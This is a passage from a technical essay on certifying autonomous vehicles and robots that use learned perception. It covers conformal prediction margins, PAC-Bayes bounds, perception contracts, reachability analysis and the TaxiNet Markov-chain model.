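The Beta distribution requires independent errors, whereas exchangeability is enough for the marginal claim. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that the observed distribution of exchangeable errors need not approach their true distribution as n grows. In an extreme case, a team has ten recorded images, each with a different error. It picks nine images at random for calibration at the 90% level and tests on the tenth. The margin is the largest of the nine errors, so it covers the test image unless that image has the largest error of all ten, which happens one time in ten. The marginal coverage is therefore exactly 90%, but for any particular choice of nine images, the coverage is either 100% or zero.

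### A stricter rank gives a nested guarantee

The team can make the claim hold for the calibration set in hand by choosing a higher rank, which widens the margin. Let q be the true 90% margin, the smallest that covers at least 90% of future errors. Nobody knows q, but it doesn't depend on the calibration set. If the errors vary continuously, each calibration error has a 10% chance of exceeding q, so the number that exceed it is binomial with an average of 100 out of 1,000.

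If the team uses the 916th smallest error as its margin, 84 calibration errors lie above it. The margin is too small only if it is below q, which can happen only if at most 84 errors exceed q. The binomial probability of this is 4.9%. So with probability at least 95% over the calibration set, the margin covers at least 90% of future images, which is a nested guarantee for single images:

Pr over D [ Pr ( the next error is within the margin ) ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − α.

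The team can use the same calibration errors to set the margin and certify it, without the union bound that reusing data normally requires. The candidate margins are ordered by size, so every one that is too small lies below q, and the team needs only one binomial probability, at q. The calculation is the same as Clopper–Pearson's. For 84 errors in 1,000 images, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the error rate is just under 10%. Vovk points out this similarity to the ordinary estimate from held-out data. The ordinary estimate uses the number of errors the network actually made, while the conformal calculation uses a number fixed in advance.

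The difference between the marginal and nested claims is greatest at low miss rates. For ε = 0.001, the standard rank gives a finite margin only with at least 999 images, and with exactly 999 the margin is the largest error in the set. The probability that this margin covers less than 99.9% of future images is 0.999^999, or 37%. To reduce that probability to 5% while still using the largest error, the team needs 2,995 images, the same number as in the zero-failure rule. The numbers match because in both cases the risk is that the network makes a kind of error that never occurs in the sample.

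Park, Matni and colleagues (2020) apply the stricter rank to image classifiers in *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction*. The classifier scores each label, and the prediction set contains every label whose score reaches a threshold. The algorithm finds the largest number of misses k such that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability ε has a chance below α of being at most k. It then sets the threshold as high as possible while ensuring that the set omits the true label for at most k of the n images.

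They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 20,000 images, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.00001. The rule permits about 140 misses, compared with the 200 that a 1% miss rate would produce on average. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis bound, a general-purpose bound from learning theory, gave no valid threshold because its safety allowance at this sample size is about 3.5 percentage points, more than the entire 1% miss rate permitted. Park and colleagues also found that the size of the sets depended much more on ε than on α. This is consistent with the zero-failure rule, where α appears only inside a logarithm.

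The sets were much larger for images that the network labelled wrongly. A set contains the true label at the promised rate, but a car's cautious controller must brake whenever the set contains both "obstacle" and "clear road". Park and colleagues also tested an object tracker on pairs of consecutive frames from 99 videos. Frames from one video are correlated, so the binomial calculation is less justified for the tracker than for ImageNet.

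*Moment-Calibrated Conformal Prediction with Side Information* (2026) gives some calibration errors more weight than others. Because these weights depend on the data, the rank-based proof of the guarantee fails, and the replacement bound needs an extra allowance for possible error in the weights.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) considers coverage at individual inputs. By Markov's inequality, if the miss rate averages 10% over all inputs, at most 20% of inputs can have a miss rate of 50% or more. This is a weak guarantee for a car, since that 20% could include every image of a cyclist at dusk.

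### Checking the margin and counting future misses

*Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) warns that when a team tests its finished margin on fresh images, the result depends on chance in both the calibration set and the finite test set. With 1,000 images in each and a 90% margin at the standard rank, the observed coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, to which the two sets contribute almost equally. Chance could therefore easily produce an observed coverage of 88.5%, and the team can't tell from that figure whether its margin is too narrow or the test images were unusually hard. A Clopper–Pearson interval on the test errors at least accounts for the variation in the test set.

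The nested guarantee concerns the long-run fraction of images within the margin. Over a limited number of future images, the observed fraction can fall below 90% even if the true coverage is above it. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) describes Small-Sample Beta Correction, a rule for choosing the rank for one deployed predictor from the requested coverage and confidence. It has a variant for the fraction observed over a fixed number of future cases. For 1,000 calibration images, a 90% target and 95% confidence, the long-run version gives rank 916. Guaranteeing that at least 900 of the next 1,000 estimates will be within the margin raises the rank to about 922. The 95% is then a probability over the random draw of both the calibration set and those 1,000 future images, rather than the calibration set alone.

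## Can the data that trained the network also certify it?

A team has to label its held-out images and can't use them for training. The training images already have labels and usually far outnumber the held-out ones, so it would be convenient to count the network's errors on the training images instead. Learning theory offers ways to do this, but they have to correct for the training images' influence on the network.

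### Why the training error is too low

Training selects weights that do well on one particular set of images, and part of that performance is usually luck. Suppose 1,000 networks each have a true error rate of 10% and make their errors independently. Each has a 0.5% chance of making no errors on 50 images, but the chance that at least one of them makes none is 99.4%. If a team keeps a network that made no errors and applies the zero-failure rule to the same 50 images, it will claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5.8%, although the true rate is 10%.

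Training a neural network searches through far more than 1,000 candidates. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained a network with 472,000 weights on handwritten digits with randomly assigned labels. The labels had no pattern to learn, yet the network misclassified only 0.7% of the training images. It misclassified 50.8% of new images, about the same as random guessing.

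### Counting every network that training could return

The simplest correction is to treat the search as a multiple-testing problem. Let H be the set of networks that training could return, and let |H| be its size.

1. As in the zero-failure rule, a fixed network with an error rate above ε gets all n images right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. By the union bound, the probability that any such network in H gets them all right is at most |H| · e^(−εn).
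3. Setting this equal to α and solving for n gives

n ≥ ( ln|H| + ln(1/α) ) / ε.

With that many images, the probability is at least 1 − α that every network in H that makes no errors on the training images has an error rate of at most ε. The claim therefore covers whichever of these networks training produces.

A network with one million weights of 32 bits each can take 2^32,000,000 forms, so ln|H| is about 22.2 million. For ε = 0.01, the team needs about 2.2 billion training images, only 300 of which come from the term for α = 0.05. With held-out data, 299 images without an error support the same claim. A team with 55,000 training images that solved the formula for ε would get about 403, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. The team could certify an error rate of 1% from those images only if the network had no more than 24 weights.

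The count is wasteful because it treats all networks alike, including the vast majority that training would never return. A team could assign larger shares of α in advance to the networks it considers more likely, but there are so many possible networks that each share would still be tiny. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this problem by certifying a neighbourhood of similar networks at once.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

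A team first chooses a probability distribution P over the network's weights, called the prior, without looking at the training data. It then uses the data to choose a second distribution Q, called the posterior. The certified machine draws its weights at random from Q each time it makes a prediction. The theorem, in the version that Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2018), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, use, is that with probability at least 1 − α over the training data, every Q satisfies

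kl( ê(Q) ‖ e(Q) ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / α) ] / n.

- ê(Q) is the average error rate on the n training images of networks drawn from Q.
- e(Q) is their average error rate on new images, which the team wants to bound.
- KL(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q(w)/p(w)) over weights w drawn from Q, where q and p are the two densities. It is zero if Q equals P and grows as Q concentrates on weights that were improbable under P.
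- kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) is the same divergence for two coins with probabilities a and b.

To get a bound on e(Q), a computer finds the largest value that satisfies the inequality. A looser version is easier to read:

e(Q) ≤ ê(Q) + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n / α) ] / (2n) ).

The proof starts with networks drawn from P. The data had no influence on these networks, so their training errors are unbiased, and the average of exp(n · kl(ê‖e)) over datasets is at most 2√n. By Markov's inequality, the average of this exponential over P exceeds 2√n/α with probability at most α. By the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, the average of any function f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under P. Taking f = n · kl(ê‖e) gives the theorem, since kl is convex. The inequality holds for all Q simultaneously, so the team may use the same data to choose Q.

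The prior does not have to express anyone's belief, and the posterior does not have to come from Bayes' rule. A badly chosen prior makes the bound loose but not false, so α is still a frequentist probability over datasets. If P is uniform over 50 networks and Q always picks the same one, the divergence is ln 50, or about 3.9, which is the ln|H| from the counting argument.

### The price on handwritten digits

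Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first bounds below 100% for networks with many more weights than training images. They trained six networks, with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights, on 55,000 images to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. After training each network normally, they spread its weights out into a bell-shaped distribution Q, as wide as they could make it without causing many errors. They centred P on the random weights from which training had started, because these were independent of the data and closer to the final weights than zero was.

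The bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3%, each with a confidence of 96.5%. For the network with the lowest bound, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits. Writing down its 471,000 weights at 32 bits each would take 15 million bits. The divergence is much smaller because most digits of most weights hardly affect the output, and Q does not specify those digits. If the divergence were zero, the bound would be just over 3%, so the divergence accounts for nearly all of the gap between the bound and the 2.8% training error.

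Limits from held-out images were around 3%, but Dziugaite and Roy had 10,000 extra images for testing. For a fair comparison, suppose a team has only the 55,000 images, trains on 45,000 and tests on the other 10,000. The original network, before its weights were randomised, was wrong on 1.8% of the test images. If training on fewer images raised the error rate to 3%, the Clopper–Pearson limit at the same confidence would be 3.3%, about a fifth of the PAC-Bayes bound.

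The training data compares even worse when a perception model needs a separate error rate for each distance bin, because n shrinks while the divergence stays the same. If a team split the 55,000 images equally into 30 bins and the divergence remained 5,144, the bound on the error rate in each bin would be about 95%.

The bound also applies only to the randomised network, which misclassified 3.4% of the test images, not to the more accurate network that Dziugaite and Roy started from. Later work, including *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, seeks bounds for the unmodified trained network.

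### Certifying whole runs instead of images

PAC-Bayes bounds have done better in robotics, where Majumdar and colleagues apply them to complete runs. They replace the image in the theorem with an environment, such as a room full of obstacles, and the network with a control policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into commands. The error becomes the cost of a run, which is 1 if the robot collides and 0 if it does not. With probability at least 1 − α over N training environments,

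C(Q) ≤ Ĉ(Q) + √( [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N / α) ] / (2N) ),

where Ĉ(Q) is the average cost in the training environments and C(Q) the expected cost in a new one. For a cost of 0 or 1, the right-hand side serves as the β(D) of a nested guarantee. No perception model is necessary, because each run already includes the sensor, the network, the controller and the motion, along with any errors that build up from one time step to the next. The theorem assumes that the training environments and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. The team must also be able to find out how every candidate policy would have fared in every training environment, which in practice usually requires a simulator.

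Majumdar and colleagues tested this on a simulated ground vehicle that steers among 20 to 40 cylinders using 20 distance readings, a simulated robot arm that grasps objects using depth images, and a small real drone. All the bounds in the following table have 99% confidence.

| Task | Training environments | Bound on failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle, 50 policies | 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
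| Ground vehicle, 50 policies | 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| Ground vehicle, 50 policies | 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |
| Robot arm, neural network | 2,000 objects | 29.4% | 18.0% |
| Drone, 100 policies | 1,000 (simulated) | 11.4% | 2 of 20 real flights |

The vehicle chooses among only 50 policies, which limits the divergence to at most 3.9 and keeps the bounds close to the observed rates. When Majumdar and colleagues let ten parameters of the policy vary continuously, the observed failure rate after training on 100 environments fell to 7.5%, but the bound rose to 22.4%.

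The drone flights are weaker evidence than they seem. Two failures in 20 flights are compatible with a true failure rate between 1.2% and 31.7%. The theorem also covers only new simulated environments, not real ones. The drone had no obstacle sensor. Instead, a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the obstacles, and a computer used their positions to simulate depth readings, so the flights did not test perception from a real camera.

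Veer and Majumdar (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, extended the method to a neural network that reads 50 × 50 pixel depth maps and steers a simulated drone by choosing among 25 short, precomputed manoeuvres. To keep the divergence small despite the network's 13,943 weights, they trained the prior on 480 separate environments, drew 50 networks from it, and used the remaining data only to decide how often to use each one. With 4,000 environments for this second step, the bound was 21.55% and the estimated true cost was 18.43%. For a simulated four-legged robot on rough ground, the figures were 20.73% and 17.81%.

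Veer and Majumdar interpret the first bound as a guarantee that the drone gets through 78.45% of new obstacle courses on average. However, their cost is the fraction of the 12-second run left when the drone collides. A drone that crashed 9.5 seconds into every run would have a cost of about 21% and satisfy the bound. To limit the probability of a collision, they would have to give every collision a cost of 1, as Majumdar and colleagues did for the ground vehicle.

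### One controller instead of a random choice

A carmaker would rather install one fixed network than have each car draw one at random, but the average failure rate over Q does not determine the failure rate of a single draw. If the average is 10%, a tenth of the networks could fail in every run and the rest never. Majumdar and colleagues list fixed policies as future work, particularly for safety-critical uses, and *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) pursues a similar aim for prediction.

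Boroujeni, Galimberti and colleagues (2025), in *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, use a bound for a single controller θ drawn once from Q:

L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + [ ln( q(θ)/p(θ) ) + ln(1/α) ] / λ + λC² / (8n).

Here L is the expected cost, L̂ the average cost over n recorded sequences of disturbances, C the highest possible cost, and λ a positive constant that the team fixes in advance. The α now covers both an unlucky dataset and an unlucky draw of the controller. Boroujeni and colleagues assume that the dynamics are known, that the system is stable or has already been stabilised by another controller, and that the controller receives the true state, so there is no camera or perception network in the loop. If a cost has no upper limit, they compress it with a function that levels off at C, and the bound applies to the compressed cost.

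*PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (Herceg, 2026) avoids the upper limit by assuming a linear system with Gaussian disturbances and a quadratic cost. It describes each controller by how the system responds to disturbances. The cost is convex in this description, so the cost of the average response is at most the average cost of the individual responses. An engineer can therefore install the controller that produces the average response, and the certificate still holds. This doesn't work for steering around obstacles, because the average of a path that passes a tree on the left and one that passes it on the right may lead into the tree.

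*RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* by Polevoy, Capalongo and colleagues (2026) describes a fixed-wing aircraft that navigates with a depth camera and recalculates its bounds during flight from sampled control policies. The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, the aircraft's chance of staying within a safe set for the next few steps is at least 1 − β. To look ahead, the method needs a model of the aircraft's random motion and a second network that predicts what the camera will see. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of both models, and it covers a short horizon from the current state instead of a whole flight.

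### Training data or held-out data?

For the ground vehicle, there is little benefit in avoiding a held-out test set, which is the usual argument for training-set bounds. The policy chosen from 100 environments failed 8.7% of the time, so a team with 1,000 environments could choose its policy on 100 and test it on the other 900. At that rate it would see about 78 failures, and the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate would be 11.1% at 99% confidence, compared with the PAC-Bayes bound of 12.1%.

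With only 100 environments in total, the training-set (PAC-Bayes) bound was 17.8%, slightly lower than a held-out test would probably give. Testing on 80 environments and seeing 7 failures, for example, gives a held-out limit of 18.9%, and the remaining 20 may be too few to choose a good policy. The lower PAC-Bayes bound was partly luck, because the formula can only give 17.8% from 100 environments if the training failure rate was below 5%, well under the true rate. Still, training-set bounds should be most useful when data is scarce.

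Data was plentiful in these experiments, however. One simulated run of the ground vehicle took about 0.01 seconds, so testing a finished policy in 10,000 fresh environments would take under two minutes. Saving data would matter more if the environments were real streets or buildings, but then the team would need a way to replay each candidate policy in them.

PAC-Bayes bounds can also guide training, since minimising the bound discourages overfitting. In the grasping experiment, the network trained this way succeeded on 82.0% of new objects, against 78.0% for one with the same architecture trained only to minimise training loss. This is a single comparison on 1,000 objects. Even if the advantage is real, a team can get it by training with the PAC-Bayes formula and still certify the network on held-out data.

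Training-set bounds have a clearer advantage when a team makes many attempts. Each time a team retrains after a failed check on held-out data, it needs fresh images and a further share of α. A PAC-Bayes bound holds for every Q at once, so the team can retrain repeatedly on the same data without changing α, if it keeps its original prior. A team that adjusts the prior after seeing a disappointing bound loses this protection, so an assessor would have to check when the team fixed the prior. With held-out data, the assessor only has to establish that the team didn't use the test images to build the network. For a finished network and a reasonable supply of labelled data, the held-out test is the better basis for a certificate.

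## How does a bound on perception error become a proof about the whole system?

If a braking car's distance estimate is never more than two metres off, its controller can treat every obstacle as two metres closer than it appears. An engineer can then prove that the car stops in time for every sequence of errors within the bound. The proof doesn't use probabilities, so β is zero if the bound is correct, and the nested guarantee becomes "with probability at least 1 − α, every run is safe". Such a bound is hard to obtain because engineers measure errors at a limited number of positions and the car also visits others. A bound from random data also usually allows some errors to exceed it.

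### From the training states to the states in between

Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, study machines with known linear dynamics. They assume that the state x fully determines the image, so the network's error e(x) is a fixed function of the state. At the states where the team collected training images, the error is known and is at most R. Their smoothness assumption is that, within a radius r of each training state, the error changes by at most S per metre of distance from that state. This leads to two inequalities:

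1. error ≤ R + S · (distance from the training states)
2. distance from the training states ≤ d + φ · error

In the second inequality, d is how far the machine would stray from the training states if perception were perfect. The controller's sensitivity φ is the largest deviation that errors of at most one metre can cause, whatever their order. Good perception keeps the machine near the training states, where perception stays good. An error affects only later positions, so both bounds can be proved one time step at a time without circular reasoning.

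Substituting one inequality into the other gives the main theorem. If

φ ≤ (1 − d/r) / (S + R/r),

then at every time step

error ≤ (S·d + R) / (1 − S·φ).

The printed theorem has d instead of S·d in the numerator, but the steps of the proof lead to S·d.

Suppose the perception error is at most 0.1 metres at the training states and grows by at most 0.2 metres for each metre away from them (S = 0.2), up to a distance of 2 metres. If the planned path stays within 0.5 metres of the training states, φ may be at most 3, because above that the machine might leave the region where the smoothness assumption holds. A controller with φ = 2 keeps the error to at most about 0.33 metres and the machine within 1.17 metres of the training states. Dean and colleagues also construct an error function for which the machine loses stability as soon as S·φ reaches 1, so even a better proof could not guarantee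 stability in general without keeping S·φ below 1.

They tested the method on synthetic images of a blurry white circle and on dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. In both cases, the controller steered a point mass, which is much simpler than a car, along a repeating path. Over 200 runs, controllers designed to satisfy the condition on φ kept the point mass near the training states, while two standard designs let it drift away until perception failed. One of the perception methods matched visual landmarks against about 200 reference images. Such matching can fail abruptly, which would violate the smoothness assumption. The theorem therefore may not explain why those runs were safe.

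Neither α nor β appears in the theorem, because all the uncertainty is in the value of S. Dean and colleagues estimate S by sampling densely around each training state and taking the steepest change they find. To turn this into an upper bound, they add a margin that depends on another smoothness constant, which is also unknown. The number of samples rises steeply with the number of state variables. A grid with 20 points per variable has 400 points for two variables and 64 million for six. Dean and colleagues also warn that resampling the data, a common way to estimate uncertainty, is unreliable for a maximum such as S.

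### Perception contracts: how accurate must the network be?

One can also start from the safety requirement and work out which errors it allows. Suppose a car needs 20 metres to stop and brakes whenever the estimated distance is below 25 metres. At a true distance of 40 metres, any estimate is acceptable because the car can still brake later. Just above 20 metres, the estimate must be below 25 metres, so the network may overestimate by almost 5 metres or underestimate by any amount. A single two-metre limit would not express this range of allowed errors.

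A perception contract records these allowances. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that assigns a set of estimates M(x) to each true state x. It must satisfy two conditions for a chosen set R of safe states:

- Conformance: in every state in R, and in every environment considered, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: from every state in R, whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, the next state is also in R.

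If both conditions hold, a machine that starts in R never leaves it. Correctness involves only the controller and the dynamics, so software can prove it, but conformance depends on the network and has to be tested on data.

Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, built such sets for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn, both in simulation. They divided the state space into cells and, in each cell, fitted a linear function to the network's typical estimate. They then used program-analysis tools on the controller's code to find the largest set, centred on that fitted estimate, for which the machine stays safe.

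The network may still produce estimates outside the set. Hsieh and colleagues measure the fraction inside, which they call precision, and report that for parts of the state space it is over 90%, with a probability of at least 0.9. They conclude that the car is safe in those parts because the network probably conforms to the contract. That conclusion is too strong, because a precision of 90% allows up to one estimate in ten to violate the contract. Over ten images, the union bound on the probability of a violation reaches 1. A violation may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer applies after a violation occurs.

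Low precision doesn't always indicate danger, because the precision was sometimes low in very safe states, such as when the car was centered in its lane and pointing straight ahead.

Miao and colleagues use contracts to correct the network's estimates while the car is driving. The true state is unknown then, so they use the contract in reverse to find the states that could have produced the current estimate. If the network satisfies the contract, the true state is among them. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one. For example, if the network reports an obstacle at 30 metres and could be overestimating by up to 5 metres, the car responds as if the obstacle were at 25 metres.

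Miao and colleagues tested this on simulated cruise control in different weather, using 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected car had violated its safety requirement. The correction prevented the violation in 33 of them, or 73%, and increased the average completion time by only 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was not always among those considered. Because they selected scenarios in which the car had failed, the 73% is a recovery rate, not an estimate of β for ordinary driving. They had a second neural network learn the reversed contract from examples, so conformance was again an empirical matter.

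### When the bound fails once in a thousand images

Suppose held-out data show that the error exceeds the margin in at most 0.1% of images, and a run has 1,000 images. Adding 0.001 for each image gives 1, so the union bound proves nothing about the run. Even if the rate is exactly 0.1%, the probability that a run contains an excessive error could be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if a rare camera fault spoils every image in one run out of 1,000, 63% if the errors are independent, and 100% if every run passes through a tunnel and the sunlight at the exit spoils exactly one image. The rate per image is the same in all three cases, so it can't determine the probability for a run by itself.

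In Yang and colleagues' racing-car experiment, the controller uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the car is safe, such as its distance from the nearest wall. The controller limits how fast commands can reduce this quantity, so that it never falls below zero. Conformal calibration gave an error margin of 0.34 for 75% of estimates, so Yang and colleagues tightened the rule to hold for every state within 0.35 of the estimate. The car drove in a hallway 1.5 metres wide.

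The theorem gives a probability of at least 75% that the car stays safe until the next control update. For m updates, the bound is 0.75^m, which is below 6% after ten. The controller must update before the car can move the remaining 0.01, which takes about seven milliseconds at the speeds allowed. A 30-second run therefore has more than 4,000 updates, and the proven lower bound on the probability of a safe run is practically zero.

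In simulation, the car was safe in 93 of 100 runs, compared with 16 of 100 when the controller ignored perception errors. The method clearly helped, but the theorem doesn't explain the 93%. The runs are better evidence, and they give a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval of about 86% to 97% for the probability of a safe run. To prove a 95% probability of safety for a whole run by multiplying per-update probabilities over 4,000 updates, Yang and colleagues would need a miss rate of about 0.0013% per update. At that rate, a finite conformal margin requires about 78,000 calibration measurements for each position on their grid, and they had 12,500 in total.

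### Calibrating on the worst error of each run

The team can avoid the sum over time steps by calibrating on whole runs. It records n independent runs, notes the largest error in each, and applies conformal prediction to these n numbers. With the chosen probability, the resulting margin covers the largest error in the next run, and therefore every error in that run. The errors within a run may depend on each other in any way.

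β is then no longer zero. If the error stays within the margin throughout at least 95% of runs, and the machine is provably safe in all of those, β is 5%. α is the probability that the calibration runs were unrepresentative and the margin covers less than 95% of runs.

A single margin for all runs can be very wide, because it depends on the places where the network does worst. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025), Waite, Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into M regions and record the largest error each run produces in each region. They calibrate every region at a miss rate of β/M, so the union bound sums over a few regions instead of every time step. An optimisation algorithm chooses the regions using a separate set of runs. It favours narrow margins in the states the car visits often and early in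 the run, because early uncertainty grows as the calculation proceeds.

They tested this on the mountain car with blurred images, runs of 90 steps and β = 0.05. For each step, a program computed a reachable set, which contains every position the car could be in if the errors stay within the margins. The table below gives the size of the largest set.

| Error margins | Largest reachable set |
|---|---|
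| One margin for all states | 0.939 |
| Margins that vary with time (earlier method) | 0.225 |
| Seven equal regions | 0.203 |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 |

The goal is 0.95 from the middle of the starting area, so a single margin leaves the car's position almost unknown at some point. The optimised regions halve the uncertainty of the earlier method, but the computation takes about five times as long because a reachable set may overlap several regions, and each must be handled separately. The network estimated only the position, and the controller received the true velocity.

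These sets are for starting positions between −0.51 and −0.49, but the calibration runs started anywhere between −0.55 and −0.45. The 95% coverage is an average over that wider range. The narrower range contains a fifth of the starting positions, so if all the uncovered runs started there, only 75% of the runs from that range would be covered.

The 95% is also an average over calibration sets, as in any standard conformal claim. With seven regions and 1,500 calibration runs, the standard rule sets each region's margin at the tenth-largest error. For a nested guarantee with α = 0.05 split across the regions, the team would need the fourth-largest. Then, with probability at least 95% over the calibration data, at least 95% of runs stay within the computed sets.

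Per-run calibration needs much more driving because each run counts as one sample. For β = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the zero-failure rule requires 2,995 runs instead of 2,995 images, even with a single margin set at the largest error. The team must also record the runs with the controller it intends to certify, since another controller would take the car to different states.

### What the reachability tools compute

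Waite and colleagues' program calculates forwards from the starting positions, while *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) presents a tool, RoVer-CoRe, that calculates backwards from failure. It finds every state from which errors within the margin could lead to failure before a time limit. It gives each state a value, which is the smallest distance to failure that such errors could bring about in the time left. The tool starts at the time limit, where the value is the current distance to failure, and works back through time, assuming at each moment the error that lowers the value most. A machine that starts in a state with a positive value is safe, apart from numerical error in the calculation.

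Lin and colleagues applied this to an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second and must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. They set the margins to cover a chosen fraction of the network's errors on simulated test images. They could prove the aircraft safe with margins that covered up to 99.68% of these errors. At 99.7%, the proof failed, though they found other controller settings that were still safe.

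The 99.68% applies to single images. If the camera took ten images per second, a run would have 200 images, and the union bound on the probability that at least one error exceeds the margin would be 64%. Lin and colleagues don't claim a probability for the whole run, and getting a useful one would require calibration on whole runs. They list probabilistic models of the error as future work.

The worst-case assumption matters even for errors within the margin. For a simulated rover whose position estimate deteriorates in the dark, Lin and colleagues also tried 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state. These runs missed many states that RoVer-CoRe had identified as unsafe, because random errors tend to cancel out, whereas the worst sequence keeps misleading the controller in the same direction. Random simulation is therefore too optimistic if a network misjudges the same shadow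 in image after image, though the worst-case result is too pessimistic if the network's errors are independent from one image to the next.

The choice of tool also affects how much the result overestimates the unsafe region. NNV 2.0, a widely used verifier, computed unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large for a similar rover. It encloses the possible states in simple shapes at each step, and the excess volume accumulates.

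### Replacing the camera with an image generator

An error bound requires a network that estimates something with a true value, such as a distance. Some controllers turn images directly into steering commands, so they produce no estimate to compare with the truth. For these controllers, Katz and co-workers trained a second network, the generator, to produce the image from the state and a few random numbers, called latent variables, which represent light, texture and other variation. Existing tools can analyse the generator and controller together as one network, which takes the state and latent variables as input.

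Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, combine this approach with random sampling. They draw N starting states at random and, for each one, try to prove that the machine stays safe for K steps whatever values the latent variables take. If the proof succeeds for V of the N states, then with probability at least 1 − α over the draw, the probability of a safe run from a new random starting state is at least

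V/N − √( ln(2/α) / (2N) ).

The paper calls the guarantee semi-probabilistic because it treats the starting state statistically but assumes the worst case for the scene's appearance. With the paper's values, N = 2,000 and α = 0.05, the subtracted term is 3.0 percentage points, so the bound can't exceed 97.0% even if every proof succeeds. If every proof did succeed, the zero-failure rule would give 99.85%.

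This α covers only the random draw of starting states. The theorem also assumes that for every state and every real environment, some setting of the latent variables produces an image within a fixed distance of the camera's image. Ma and colleagues checked this by searching for the best match to each image in a test set, and the average mismatch fell as they added latent variables. But the assumption must hold for every image, and the average can be low even if the generator can't reproduce a few images at all. In the driving and taxiing experiments, the images had only 8 × 16 grey pixels. For a small physical car, they adapted the generator using 400 hand-labelled photographs.

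The theorem therefore does not bound the probability that the generator is wrong, but held-out data could. A team could record new runs with the real camera and count a run as a failure if any of its images has no match within the permitted distance. The team would then add a Clopper–Pearson limit on the failure rate to the share of starting states without a proof, and α would have to cover both estimates. The search may miss a match that exists, but this only makes the result more cautious. The harder problem is that a permitted distance large enough for real street scenes may be too large for the safety proof to succeed.

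The extra work could be worthwhile when a team retrains its controller, as Ma and colleagues do to make theirs easier to verify. The team can keep the generator, because it models the camera and the scene, provided the new controller takes the system through similar states. An error bound applies to only one network, so the team would have to measure it again after retraining.

Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, avoid learned image generators because these may not produce every image the camera could see. They divide the scene into objects and calculate how each one moves in the image as the state changes. For a two-link robot arm whose upper link is at an angle between 45 and 50 degrees, this gives a guaranteed range of values for every pixel. They then carry these ranges through the controller and the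 dynamics. They demonstrate the method on standard control benchmarks, such as a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart, where a program draws every image from a few simple shapes. Nobody has a comparable list of objects and movements for a camera on a real street.

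## How is safety computed when perception errors are random?

A proof based on an error bound no longer applies once a single error exceeds the bound. A table of error probabilities avoids this problem by including every kind of error and how often it occurs. A computer can then calculate how likely the errors are to combine into an accident, which gives a value for β. But the table may contain thousands of probabilities, and engineers must estimate each one from a limited number of images.

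### TaxiNet as a Markov chain

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* took this approach with TaxiNet, Boeing's taxiway network, which estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle. The researchers divided the distances into five ranges and the headings into three. They ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it reported each range. The resulting table, called a confusion matrix, is shown below for headings.

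| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. An aircraft that is heading straight has a 67.5% chance of being reported correctly, a 30.4% chance of being reported as heading left, and a 2.1% chance of being reported as heading right.

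These probabilities replace the camera and network in a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state. At every time step, the model draws a position estimate and a heading estimate at random from the tables. The controller then turns left, turns right or goes straight, and a few simple rules determine how the aircraft moves. A run fails if the aircraft gets more than 8 metres from the centreline or turns more than 35 degrees away from it. The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all the ways a run can fail.

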